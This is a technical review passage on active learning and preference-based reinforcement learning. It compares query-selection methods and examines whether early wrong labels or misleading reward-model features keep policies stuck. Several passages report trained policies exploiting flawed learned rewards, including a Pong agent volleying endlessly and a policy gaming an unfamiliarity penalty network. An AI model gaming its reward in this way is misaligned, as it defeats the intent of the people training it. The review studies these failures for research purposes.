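*Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) tests whether different query strategies can recover from a biased start. In one task, a small language model had to find hate speech against religious groups in a collection of social media comments, 1.34% of which contained it. The first 100 labelled comments included 50 examples, all targeting Muslims. The model then chose 1,000 more comments in ten rounds, and Silcock and Löwe measured how much of the hate speech against seven other religious groups it could identify in a test set. In a second task, the model had to find articles about world news and sport, but its first examples covered only world news.

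The table gives the share of each group that the final classifier found, averaged over 25 runs. It covers five of the nine strategies.

| Strategy | What it selects | Hate speech against missing groups | Hate speech against Muslims | Sports articles (missing topic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any document | 17% | 49% | 56% |
| Least confidence | Predictions closest to 50% | 2% | 10% | 90% |
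| BADGE | Uncertain and varied documents | 10% | 22% | 91% |
| Core-Set | Documents far from every labelled one | 16% | 30% | 90% |
| Discriminative | Documents least like the labelled set as a whole | 55% | 53% | 91% |

The biased start did little harm in the news task. Silcock and Löwe suggest that the classifier separated the news topics well, so it could learn to recognise sport from the first few sports articles. It was much worse at recognising hate speech, and the strategies that relied on its confidence mostly chose comments similar to those already labelled. Discriminative active learning instead trains a second classifier to tell labelled from unlabelled documents, and picks the documents this classifier rates most likely to be unlabelled. Of the 101 relevant comments it found for labelling, 94 came from the missing groups. Like every other strategy, it still produced many false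 alarms. Fewer than one in five comments flagged as hate speech against a religious group were flagged correctly.

Least confidence did badly even without a biased start. When the first examples covered all the religious groups, the classifier found 5% of the relevant test comments. From the biased start, the two figures for least confidence in the table also combine to about 5%. The biased start seems to have changed which comments the classifier found more than how many it found. An overall score would not have shown this effect, just as a walker's average return may not show which gaits it has never tried.

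Another experiment by Phillips and colleagues comes close to the intervention test for path dependence. They drew 150 random starting pools of 400 people each from arrest records in Broward County, Florida, and trained models to predict who would be arrested again within two years. For each racial group, they measured how much less often the model was confident about members of that group than about everyone else. After 1,500 further queries, models that had started with a larger gap for a group still tended to have a larger one. The starting gap accounted for 12% to 26% of the variation in the final gap, depending on the group. Since the pools were random, this is reasonable evidence of a lasting influence. But the original labels were still a fifth of the final training set, so some of the correlation would appear even if the later queries had been identical. The study also measured the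 models' confidence rather than their accuracy.

In other settings, the starting pool seems to matter little. In *On Initial Pools for Deep Active Learning*, Chandra, Desai and colleagues (2020) compared random starting pools of images with pools chosen to be varied or difficult. They couldn't show conclusively that the chosen pools gave better results in the long run. They planned to label about 10% of the images at the start and compared ordinary pools with supposedly better ones, so the result doesn't show how much harm a misleading pool would do. A walker's first labels cover a tiny, unrepresentative part of what it could do, which is closer to Silcock and Löwe's hate speech task.

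### When the policy also creates the pool

In a fixed pool, an item that the learner ignores remains available, and the experimenters can switch query rules at any time. In online preference training, a judge sees a behaviour only if the policy produces it and the query rule then selects it. A reward model that underrates striding can block striding at both steps.

How long old experience stays available also matters. Suppose that striding fills four of the walker's first 20 episodes, the reward model scores it too low, and no later episode contains it. Each session adds 20 episodes and includes ten queries. If the program draws clips at random from everything recorded so far, the first ten sessions will include about 10.5 comparisons between a stride and something else, and the next 90 only about nine, because shuffling makes up a growing share of the recordings. The total grows without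 limit, but only logarithmically with the number of sessions. If enough of these comparisons would correct the error, the error's effect is budget-bound.

If the program picks queries only from the last 100 episodes, the strides drop out after the fifth session. With a window of ten episodes, they are gone by the second. After that, no query rule can select them, so the early error is permanent unless the policy strides again.

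### Three ways to pick a query

Ideally, the program would choose the question whose answer is likely to improve the policy most. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) point out in *PEBBLE* that this is intractable, because the program would have to consider every trajectory the retrained policy might produce. Researchers use simpler rules instead.

**Uniform selection** pairs segments drawn at random from the stored episodes. It uses neither the reward model nor the current policy, so a behaviour's chance of being judged depends only on its share of the stored episodes.

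**Disagreement selection** uses the reward ensemble:

1. Draw a large batch of random pairs.
2. Have each reward network predict the probability that the judge will prefer the first segment.
3. Calculate the variance of these predictions for each pair.
4. Show the judge the pairs with the highest variance.

If three networks give a stride a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of beating a shuffle, the variance is 0.11 and the pair is a good candidate. If all three predict 50%, the variance is zero. Entropy selection, a related method, would choose the second pair because it selects pairs whose average prediction is near 50%. But if the networks predict 5%, 4% and 3%, neither method will select the pair, even if the judge would prefer the stride. The same problem appears in Dasgupta's work, where the learner doesn't check the cases it is confidently wrong about.

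**Policy-aligned selection** keeps a short list of the most recent episodes, often ten, and draws random pairs from it. Each new episode replaces the oldest one, so the judge sees roughly what the policy does now.

The evidence for uncertainty-based rules is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that disagreement and entropy selection both did better than uniform selection on Quadruped Walk, but they found no extra benefit on the simpler walker and cheetah tasks. On robot-arm tasks, the advantage also appeared mainly in the harder ones.

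### Feedback on current behaviour

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for these modest gains. A query may greatly improve the reward model's predictions about behaviour that the current policy never produces, but this does little to improve that policy. They call this query-policy misalignment.

In the first example, a point has to travel across a plane from (1, 1) to (10, 10), moving up to one unit in each direction per step. The judge compares two five-step segments and prefers the one that stays closer to the goal. It gives only eight labels, one per session. All three methods choose their first query uniformly and then follow their own rules. Uniform and disagreement selection often picked segments from places that the current policy no longer visited. Policy-aligned selection picked recent segments,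 and its policy learned to reach the goal faster.

The full method, QPA, also takes half of the policy's training data from recent episodes and turns each labelled pair into 20 pairs of shorter snippets with the same label. The table shows average returns over five runs for QPA, PEBBLE with disagreement selection, and a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA | True reward |
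|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker Walk | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker Walk | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
| Quadruped Walk | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid Stand | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid Stand | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |

With 100 labels on Walker Walk, the gap of 414 is more than four times its standard error of roughly 94. On Quadruped Walk, the gap of 179 is smaller than its standard error. Adding only the new query rule to PEBBLE also clearly improved results on Walker Walk, Walker Run and Cheetah Run, so the other two changes don't account for the whole gain.

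With 5,000 labels, PEBBLE's humanoid looks stuck, but separate runs with 10,000 labels did more than ten times as well. On Walker Walk, PEBBLE gets closer to QPA as the number of labels increases. Both patterns suggest that much of PEBBLE's disadvantage comes from having too few labels.

Hu and colleagues also tried drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer and the rest from recent episodes, but performance fell on the locomotion tasks they tested. They argue that searching the buffer for highly rewarding behaviour wastes labels because it finds such behaviour only by chance. They think the policy should do the exploring, and they found that QPA did worse without the term in its learning algorithm that encourages random actions.

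This result is the best evidence against spending a fixed share of queries on old behaviour, but it concerns average performance within a limited budget. If one run in 20 were stuck because the reward model had wrongly rejected a good gait, occasional queries about old clips might get that run unstuck while slightly slowing the other 19. An average over five runs would probably show only the slowdown. Hu and colleagues didn't plant any early errors, so they couldn't measure how often either rule corrects them.

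Their theoretical argument has the same gap. It relies on a bound of the same form as the one given earlier for RIME, the method for unreliable labels, with an extra term for errors in the policy's value estimates. This bound also covers only what the current policy does, so it guarantees nothing about a stride the policy has abandoned. The narrowness of policy-aligned queries partly prompted PB2, a later method for simulated control.

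QPA's results were also less consistent in a later comparison. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) used QPA as a baseline for R4, a method that learns from ratings of single clips. QPA beat PEBBLE by 627 to 246 on Walker Walk but lost by 63 to 215 on Quadruped Run and by 6 to 30 on Humanoid Stand. Results varied a lot between runs, and differences in setup may explain part of the reversal. Still, the advantage of asking about recent behaviour doesn't seem to hold for every task and budget.

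### Combining the criteria in DUO

An old episode may show much the same behaviour as the current policy, so older clips can be as relevant as recent ones. *DUO*, by Feng, Jiang and colleagues, therefore selects episodes by how likely the current policy would be to take the same actions. The name stands for diverse, uncertain and on-policy, and the method picks queries in three stages.

First, it gives each stored episode $\tau$ a score for how well it matches the current policy $\pi$:

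$$O(\tau)=\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

It then draws episodes with probability proportional to

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{O(\tau)-\mu}{s}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the buffer. It cuts the chosen episodes into segments and pairs them at random.

Second, it discards every pair on which all the reward networks predict the same winner. It ranks the remaining pairs by the difference between the highest and lowest predicted probabilities. This spread measures uncertainty that more training data could reduce, and a pair that all the networks rate at 50% has a spread of zero.

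Third, it removes near-duplicates. It groups pairs whose predicted reward differences are similar across time steps, then shows the judge only the pair nearest the centre of each group. If many of the uncertain pairs are alike, the judge gets fewer questions in that session, so the remaining budget lasts longer.

Over five runs per task, DUO outperformed PEBBLE, QPA and three other methods on most of seven simulated control tasks. It fell slightly behind QPA on Cheetah Run. On Door Open, it reached a final success rate similar to the other methods' with about 2,760 labels, while they used nearly their whole budget. Feng and colleagues also found that removing any one of the three criteria hurt performance.

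In a small test, a real person answered 150 questions each for DUO and PEBBLE to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg. The robot trained with DUO did so in all ten evaluations, while the one trained with PEBBLE hardly stood up. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the test involved only one person, who already knew the task.

DUO can still leave an underrated behaviour unexamined. It saves labels by skipping comparisons that look irrelevant or settled, and a confident early error can make an important comparison look like both. For example, the buffer might contain an old stride when the walker now shuffles. If the current policy is less likely than average to take the actions in the stride episode, the formula gives that episode a probability of zero. Even if the episode passed this stage, the second stage would discard any comparison in which all the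 networks wrongly predicted that the shuffle would win.

### Comparing the best guess with the worst

Language-model researchers face a similar choice when they pick which two answers to compare. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested nine ways of choosing them. Thirty open-weight models each answered every prompt. An ensemble estimated each answer's reward and how uncertain that estimate was, a selection method chose two answers, and a large language model judged them. The researchers then trained the ensemble on all the labels collected so far before moving to the next batch of prompts.

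Three of the methods came from research on duelling bandits, in which a learner chooses two actions and sees only which one wins. InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. Double Thompson sampling draws two random sets of plausible rewards and takes the best answer under each, so it tends to compare two answers that look good. MaxMinLCB looks for a strong answer and the answer most likely to beat it.

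Melikidze and colleagues proposed two alternatives that look for pairs of answers with a large difference in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws two random sets of plausible rewards, then pairs the answer that scores highest under one with the answer that scores lowest under the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap between the first answer's highest plausible reward and the second answer's lowest.

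They then used each set of labels to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, first as an average over four benchmarks and then on a test of reward models. Both scales run from 0 to 1.

| Selection method | Trained model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
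| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed models trained on 60,000 comparisons chosen at random or by the bandit methods. Melikidze and colleagues explain that two strong answers give DPO little to learn from, while a clear difference in quality gives a cleaner signal. A simple rule that always preferred a large Qwen model's answer to one from a small model in the same family, without using a judge, did slightly better still on the four benchmarks. It improved the average by 0.137 but raised the reward model's score by only 0.100.

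Comparing extremes could also help to correct underestimates. Suppose that the ensemble estimates the rewards of three answers at 2.0, 1.8 and −1.0, but the third answer's true reward is 3.0. Double Thompson sampling will almost always compare the first two. DRTS will usually compare the first with the third, because the third has the lowest estimate, and a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model will prefer the third 73% of the time. DRTS would rarely show the judge an underrated answer with a middling score, because most of the 30 candidates score between the two extremes.

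The experiment doesn't test this, since nobody planted errors and the answers came from fixed models. A bad early estimate could affect which answers the judge compared, but it couldn't stop the models from writing them. If the model in training had supplied the answers, a badly underrated kind of answer might have become too rare to appear among the 30 candidates.

### Exploring before the first question

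All these rules depend on what the policy has already done. At the start of training, that is very little, since an untrained walker mostly twitches and falls. Lee and colleagues therefore let the policy explore for 10,000 steps before PEBBLE asks its first question. During this time, it earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has visited before:

$$r(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert,$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state to $s$ in the replay buffer. A walker lying in its usual position has many close neighbours and earns little. A new posture or movement earns more. The first queries can then compare a wider range of behaviour, and the policy starts its real training with some control over its body.

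Lee and colleagues tested how much this exploration phase contributed on Quadruped Walk, with 1,400 labels and ten runs per version. Rescoring old experience with the latest reward model gave a large improvement on its own. Adding the exploration phase made the robot learn faster and reach a higher final level, so the effect of those ten thousand early steps was still present after 1,400 labels.

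This doesn't prove that the first labels were responsible. PEBBLE also trains its policy on the exploratory experience, which might help even if the first reward model were no better. Lee and colleagues also added the exploration phase to Preference PPO, an older method that learns only from fresh experience, and performance improved on the quadruped and walker tasks. The benefit to Preference PPO must have come from more informative labels or a better starting policy, but the experiment can't separate the two. A follow-up experiment could do so by using the exploratory clips for the first queries and then resetting both the policy and the replay buffer.

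Exploration also favours new behaviour whether or not it is useful. A walker could spend its first 10,000 steps falling over in different ways without taking a stride. If policy-aligned selection then keeps only the last ten episodes, the clips from the exploration phase disappear from the query pool within about 10,000 steps. People have to judge any useful behaviour in those clips before then, or the agent has to produce it again.

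### Asking more questions early

Another way to reduce early errors is to collect a larger share of the labels near the start of training. R4, the rating-based method by Kharyal and colleagues, collects feedback often at first and gradually less often as training continues. A person rates single clips on a scale such as bad, neutral and good. R4 then trains the reward model so that clips with higher ratings get higher predicted returns.

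Comparisons can rank two groups of gaits against each other only if some query connects them, whereas ratings don't need that link. If the judge rates a hop as neutral and a stride as good, the reward model can learn their order even though the judge never saw them together. This works only if the judge uses the scale consistently, but Kharyal and colleagues deliberately allow the categories to change during training. Early on, poor clips are divided into finer categories, which merge into one when better behaviour appears.

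R4 chooses its clips from the 50 most recent episodes, taking some from episodes with high predicted returns and the rest from episodes with lower ones. As with DRTS, a person therefore sees some behaviour that the reward model scores low, but only if the policy has produced it recently.

The early-heavy schedule appears to have little effect on its own. Kharyal and colleagues removed the schedule and the clip-selection rule from R4 and tested it on three tasks. On two of them, it did about as well without either. Either one alone was enough to maintain performance, and using both gave small but consistent gains. When they gave the same schedule to competing methods, including PEBBLE and QPA, results stayed about the same or got worse. R4's advantage over those methods therefore can't come mainly from the schedule.

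These tests compared schedules only by overall performance and didn't measure how long the effects of early wrong labels lasted. Researchers could measure this by running the intervention test for path dependence under each schedule, with the same wrong labels at the start of each altered run. If early questions help correct the error, the gap between the altered and unaltered runs should close sooner under the early-heavy schedule.

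The effect of asking more questions early probably depends on what is causing the error. If the buffer already contains strides and the reward model underrates them because of one bad label, more questions in the next session could correct it before the walker settles into shuffling. If the walker hasn't taken a stride yet, people will only be ranking different ways of twitching and falling, and their labels would be more useful later, once there are strides to judge.

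Some results favour saving labels for later. DUO's third stage often selects fewer questions per session than planned, which spreads the label budget over more of training. When Feng and colleagues gave the competing methods a similarly long feedback period on Quadruped Walk, they all improved, but DUO still performed best. Hu and colleagues found that QPA's progress on some difficult tasks stalled after feedback ended. A reward model trained on recent behaviour becomes less reliable as the policy's behaviour changes, and without further labels nobody can correct its mistakes on the new behaviour.

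## Experiments in simulated control: are policies trapped?

Simulated robots are well suited to studying the lasting effects of early errors. Experimenters know the true reward, can get labels for free from a scripted judge, and can rerun training with one part of its history changed. The intervention test would change only the first labels, but researchers have usually varied other things, such as when the labels arrive, how the program collects later clips, or what the reward network predicts before it has any labels. Their results still narrow down what can keep a policy from improving.

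### Labels at the start or throughout

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared collecting preference labels throughout training with collecting them all at the start. Both schedules used the same number of labels per run, 700 on the robot tasks and about 5,500 on Atari games. Policies trained with labels collected only at the start did poorly.

One example is Pong, where a player wins a point when the opponent misses the ball and loses one for missing it. With early labels only, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward model had learned only half of the scoring rule, and the judge never saw how a policy trained on it would play.

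When feedback continued through training, 3,300 labels were enough for the Pong policy to match or come close to one trained on the real score. But those runs may never have started volleying endlessly, so we can't tell whether the later labels repaired the error or prevented it. To find out, someone would have to let a run start volleying and only then resume feedback.

Comparing more clips might not correct the reward model. Two clips of steady volleying both earn zero points, so the scripted judge rates them as equal, and no number of such ties would train the reward model to assign a higher reward to winning a point. The correction requires a clip in which a player scores, which policies that act partly at random will probably produce eventually.

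The runs with continuing feedback also received many of their labels early, because Christiano and colleagues halved the query rate each time the number of training steps doubled. Their comparison is therefore between feedback that becomes less frequent and feedback that stops, and it doesn't show that late labels are more useful than early ones.

### Fifty more rounds of comparisons

Tien and colleagues did continue the feedback after a failure. An experiment in the paper's appendix starts from a reward model and a policy like those behind the spinning arm, trained on a fixed set of comparisons, then repeats four steps:

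1. Run the latest policy to get ten new attempts at the task.
2. Have the scripted judge compare each new attempt with every attempt in the original dataset, and with the other new ones.
3. Add these comparisons to the old ones and train the existing reward model for ten more passes.
4. Train the existing policy for 100 more iterations on the updated reward.

After 50 rounds, the reward model made very few errors on test comparisons, but the policy still scored poorly on the true reward and rarely succeeded.

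A shortage of labels can't explain this. The smallest of Tien and colleagues' original datasets contained 40 attempts and 780 comparisons. Adding ten new attempts per round would add 445 comparisons each round, or about 22,000 over the whole experiment. For their largest dataset, which had 324 attempts and 52,326 comparisons, the total would be about 164,000. New comparisons outnumbered the old ones by at least three to one.

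This doesn't look like a decoy either, where the learner never collects evidence about the better behaviour. The original dataset includes attempts by a policy trained on the true reward, some with no random actions mixed in. In every round, the judge compared the current policy's attempts with those good ones. These comparisons gave the reward model direct evidence that its policy was doing worse.

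That leaves three possible causes: the early data, the fine-tuning, and the features that the reward model used. The early data is a weak candidate because its labels were correct and it became a small minority of the total. Fine-tuning is more plausible. Neither network was ever restarted from scratch, so both may have retained effects of the original training, and ten passes a round may not have been enough to remove them. Training new networks on all the data after round 50 would have tested this, but Tien and colleagues don't report such a run.

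The strongest evidence suggests that the features caused the failures. In the main experiments, new networks trained from scratch also failed, even with a lot of data. The table shows success rates averaged over three runs.

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
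| Scratching an itch | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97% |

In the reaching task, Tien and colleagues removed inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as the arm's joint angles and speeds. The policy improved drastically, and the more of these inputs they left in, the worse it did. In the scratching task, performance rose sharply when they gave the reward model an input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched the right place. The existing inputs already contained all the information needed to work this out, but the network hadn't combined it correctly.

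The 50 rounds are therefore poor evidence of path dependence. A reward model that picks up misleading features from almost any dataset would produce the same result, whatever its first labels were. The rounds do show that on-policy feedback does not guarantee recovery, even when the judge makes no mistakes and the data includes good behaviour. Each round may also have corrected one exploit, after which the policy learned another. A low average error on test comparisons would not reveal this.

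Results differed on another of the paper's tasks, a running cheetah. With 780 comparisons, the reward model scored the poor policy trained on it higher than a good one. With 7,140 it scored them about equally, and with 52,326 it scored the good one clearly higher. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. The policy trained on the largest dataset still ran badly, though, with a true return of 1,237 against 3,447 for the good policy. They attribute this low return to the policy's training, since the reward model already ranked the two correctly. Someone looking only at the return would have wrongly blamed the reward model.

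Tien and colleagues also tried a penalty for behaviour that differs from the training data. A separate network, trained in advance and then frozen, estimated how unfamiliar each action was. The policy learned to exploit that network too, and its true performance got even worse.

### When every comparison shares the same flaw

More labels can also fail because they all leave the same ambiguity unresolved. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, built scenes with two cubes in which a simulated robot arm has to handle the larger one. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. They then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model still scored the correct attempt higher.

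Their method, ReCouPLe, adds a short reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and the reward model represents each attempt as another vector $\phi$, which it splits into a part along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_\parallel=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp=\phi-\phi_\parallel.$$

Training requires the part along the reason to account for the judge's choice. The stricter of two versions also pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both attempts' rewards, so that colour can't decide the outcome. The table compares this version with a reward model trained on comparisons alone and with a simpler method that uses the reasons as an extra training target. Each reward model learned both tasks together, and guessing would score 0.5.

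| Task, colours swapped | Method | 200 labels | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | Comparisons only | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Picking | Reasons as extra target | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Picking | ReCouPLe | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Placing | Comparisons only | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Placing | Reasons as extra target | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Placing | ReCouPLe | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

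Hwang and colleagues write that the two simpler methods quickly plateau because extra samples only reinforce their reliance on colour. This fits the placing results fairly well, since both methods got slightly worse between 1,000 and 2,000 labels, but not the picking results, where both made their largest gain over the same interval. With three runs per figure, the table is better evidence of slow and uneven progress than of a hard limit.

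The reliance on colour is clearest with camera images. A reward model trained only on picking judged 83% of ordinary pairs correctly but only 17% of pairs with swapped colours, as you would expect if it mostly followed colour.

No policy took part in collecting these labels, and none of them counted as early or late. If the picking task were put into an online loop, the policy would lift the red cube, the judge would approve, and nothing would reveal the mistake. Exploration wouldn't help, because the training scenes contain no large blue cube. Changing the first labels wouldn't help either, so this isn't path dependence. Correcting the mistake requires changing the scenes or giving the reward model other information.

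Reasons are one source of that information, and not every label needs one. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, ReCouPLe scored 0.78 on swapped picking, while a single-task reward model trained without reasons scored 0.54. But Hwang and colleagues trained each reward model from scratch, so they showed that reasons can prevent a wrong association. They didn't test whether reasons can remove one a model has already learned.

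### A policy stuck in a maze

*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) gives the most direct demonstration of a trap. A small ball has to roll through a maze to a goal. The hidden reward rises along the correct route, so a ball that heads straight for the goal and hits a wall gets little reward. The total budget is 20 comparisons.

A maze experiment trained QPA and PB² from the same first four queries. QPA, the method by Hu and colleagues, draws its queries only from the policy's recent behaviour, while PB² trains three policies at once on a shared reward model. After four labels, both reward models favoured the upper left of the maze, which is not where the best route leads. QPA's policy concentrated more and more on that region and was still there after 20 labels.

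With PB², the three policies spread into different parts of the maze. By the twelfth label, one had found a better route. The judge could then compare this route with the other two policies' behavior, and the shared reward model changed accordingly. By the sixteenth label, all three policies were heading for the high-reward region. Later feedback reversed an early error here, though this is only one illustrated example.

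This design reverses the intervention test. Driss and colleagues held the early labels fixed and varied how the later ones were collected, so the difference must come from the later process. They didn't rerun QPA with four different initial queries. If that run had reached the goal, the original four would have been decisive, but if it had still gone to the upper left, the cause would lie in the maze or the method.

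Even if the scripted judge makes no mistakes, four comparisons between poor routes can easily make the least bad area look like the best one.

Driss and colleagues also report average returns over five runs, including those of a third system. This system also trains three policies but gives each its own reward network instead of a bonus for being different.

| Task | Labels | QPA | PB² | Separate reward networks |
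|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open plane | 4 | −406 | −211 | −321 |
| Open plane | 6 | −285 | −141 | −168 |
| Open plane | 8 | −235 | −179 | −214 |
| Open plane | 10 | −112 | −127 | −116 |
| Maze | 8 | 31 | 19 | 30 |
| Maze | 12 | 64 | 85 | 73 |
| Maze | 16 | 116 | 132 | 118 |
| Maze | 20 | 111 | 146 | 107 |

On the plane without walls, QPA starts far behind but catches up within ten labels. The standard deviation across its runs also falls, from about 160 to 24. If a bad start held some runs back, the effect was temporary.

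The maze results look different. QPA makes no progress between 16 and 20 labels, while PB² continues to improve. The final gap of 35 is about 2.4 times its standard error. QPA's five runs had a standard deviation of only 14, so none of them can have scored above about 139, which is below PB²'s average. The QPA runs all seem to have settled at a similar, lower level instead of splitting into lucky and unlucky ones.

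Twenty labels are too few to show whether that level is permanent. QPA's policy still acts partly at random, so with 200 labels it might have moved out of the upper left and produced better behavior for the judge to compare. Driss and colleagues describe the trapping of single policies as an empirical observation, not a formal impossibility result. The maze would suit an intervention test, since a run takes only 80,000 steps and 20 scripted answers. Researchers could do hundreds of runs, alter the first four queries in half of them, and extend the budget until the gap between the two halves closed or stayed flat.

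### How three policies share one reward model

One of PB²'s policies, the *anchor*, simply maximises the learned reward. The others also get a bonus for being recognisable. A separate network, the *discriminator*, looks at a state and guesses which policy produced it, and policy $i$ trains on

$$r_\phi(s,a)+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[R_i\ge\alpha R_{\text{ref}}]\,\log q_\psi(i\mid s).$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the learned reward and $q_\psi(i\mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to policy $i$. The indicator in the middle switches the bonus off unless the policy's learned return $R_i$ is at least $\alpha$ times the anchor's return, $R_{\text{ref}}$. Driss and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.9. After each feedback session, they copy the anchor's networks to the other policies and suspend the bonus for about 5,000 steps so that every policy first adapts to the new reward.

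The threshold keeps exploration relevant, but it also limits which early errors PB² can correct. PB² offers much less protection to behaviour that the reward model badly underrates than to behaviour that it slightly underrates. Suppose the anchor shuffles and the reward model scores shuffling at 600. Another policy keeps its bonus as long as its score is at least 540. If the reward model scores striding at 550, that policy can stride, and the judge will see strides next to shuffles. If the reward model scores striding at 300, the policy loses its bonus when it starts to stride. It then trains on the learned reward alone, which leads it back to shuffling.

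Training three policies might help simply because they gather more experience. The system with separate reward networks helps check this, because it also trains three. On the simulated walking and running tasks, it performed about as well as QPA, so the extra policies weren't enough by themselves.

A common assumption is that each network in an ensemble is a different guess about what the judge wants, so policies trained on different networks should behave differently. Driss and colleagues also tested this, and found that the networks soon gave very similar rewards and the policies' paths overlapped heavily. Disagreement selection already misses mistakes that all the networks share, and it would miss more of them if the networks agree this early. The finding concerns one standard way of building ensembles, and the navigation results are less clear-cut, because separate reward networks did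 noticeably better than QPA on the open plane with four or six labels.

Driss and colleagues mention that training several policies may also help because a single network may have *primacy bias*, an excessive influence of early experience on later learning. Their experiments don't isolate that effect.

### Little sign of a trap on the walking tasks

The maze result does not clearly extend to the walker. Driss and colleagues ran ten seeds on each of four locomotion tasks, with 100 to 1,000 labels. When the judge always picked the segment with the higher true return, PB² and QPA performed about equally well. If a lack of variety had often trapped single policies on these tasks, three varied policies should have done better.

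PB² took the lead when the judge became less reliable. In these runs, the judge answered at random whenever two segments' returns differed by less than a set threshold, either 5% or 10% of the larger return. At the 10% setting with 100 labels, PB² reached a return of about 750 on Walker Walk, compared with about 400 for QPA and about 350 for PEBBLE.

The likely reason is that varied policies give the judge pairs that are easier to compare. Two shuffles worth 30 and 28 differ by less than 10% of 30, so the judge picks between them at random. A shuffle worth 30 and a stride worth 45 differ by 15, so the judge picks correctly. A policy that always shuffles mostly produces pairs of the first kind, so a good part of its query budget goes to random answers.

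This feedback loop, in which narrow behaviour leads to worse labels, could make an early error last longer. But the random answers occurred throughout training, so the experiment measures general robustness to noise. It doesn't show how long the harm from early wrong answers lasts, or whether PB² reverses it.

### Exploration guided by earlier answers

Other methods keep a single policy and change where it explores. The exploration bonus of Ni and colleagues, for instance, depends at each position $p$ of the robot arm on the ratio

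$$g(p)=\frac{\hat f_P(p)}{\hat f_E(p)},$$

where $\hat f_P$ is an estimate of how densely the labelled data cover that position and $\hat f_E$ of how densely recent exploration does. Their system, SENIOR, also changes the queries. It picks segments in which the arm moves a lot, then pairs those that move in different directions, because people can compare them easily.

On six robot-arm tasks with five runs each, the better of two versions of SENIOR succeeded in 88% of attempts after 500,000 steps and 97% after a million. PEBBLE's success rate rose from 48% to 53%, and QPA's from 45% to 53%. When Ni and colleagues removed either the exploration bonus or the new query rule, SENIOR performed worse, but still better than the method they had started from.

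Those nearly flat averages for PEBBLE and QPA could suggest that some policies were trapped. On the window-opening task, for instance, PEBBLE's average success rate was 20% at both points. That average could come from one run that had solved the task and four that never would, or from five runs that each succeeded 20% of the time.

A simpler problem with reading the plateau as lock-in is that feedback had stopped for nearly all of the second half of training. With the settings Ni and colleagues list for PEBBLE, the labels run out by about 260,000 steps on five of the six tasks and after about 510,000 on the other. A policy's failure to improve during the second half is therefore little evidence about whether more labels would have helped it.

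Larger label budgets helped. On the door-locking task, SENIOR needed 250 labels to succeed almost every time, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. Their failures at 250 labels therefore seem to result from having too few labels, although Ni and colleagues tested the larger budgets in new runs rather than by extending the failed ones.

SENIOR raised average performance, but nobody tested whether it reverses early errors. Its bonus might reinforce some of them. A place that appears in none of the labelled clips has a $\hat f_P$ close to zero and earns almost no bonus, however promising it is. If none of the early queries covered the right part of the workspace, the arm would have to find it with almost no help from the bonus.

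Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from this kind of gap in the labelled data. They find that reward models are reliable for behaviour similar to the clips people have already compared, but become unreliable when the policy explores beyond them. Errors just outside the labelled region are the most harmful, because the next update is likely to move the policy there.

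Their method, PPE, encourages the policy to explore thinly sampled regions close to its current behaviour and mixes familiar and unfamiliar clips in the queries. The mixture is a compromise between QPA's focus on current behaviour and a wider search. It shows the judge new behaviour while keeping the reward model accurate on what the policy already does.

PPE made better use of feedback and experience than earlier methods on continuous control tasks. Like SENIOR's results, these gains are in average efficiency and don't show that a misled run recovers. PPE also stays close to the current policy, which limits what it can find. A walker might progress from shuffling to striding by taking slightly longer steps each time, if the judge prefers each gait to the last. But if the intermediate gaits make it fall over, exploring near the shuffle may never produce a stride.

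### Starting from different guesses

Experimenters can also vary the scores the reward network gives before it has any labels. Verma and Kambhampati (2023) did this on small grids in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right, and a scripted judge prefers paths that stay closer to the goal. The smaller grid has only 49 squares, so they could plot the network's initial score for every square.

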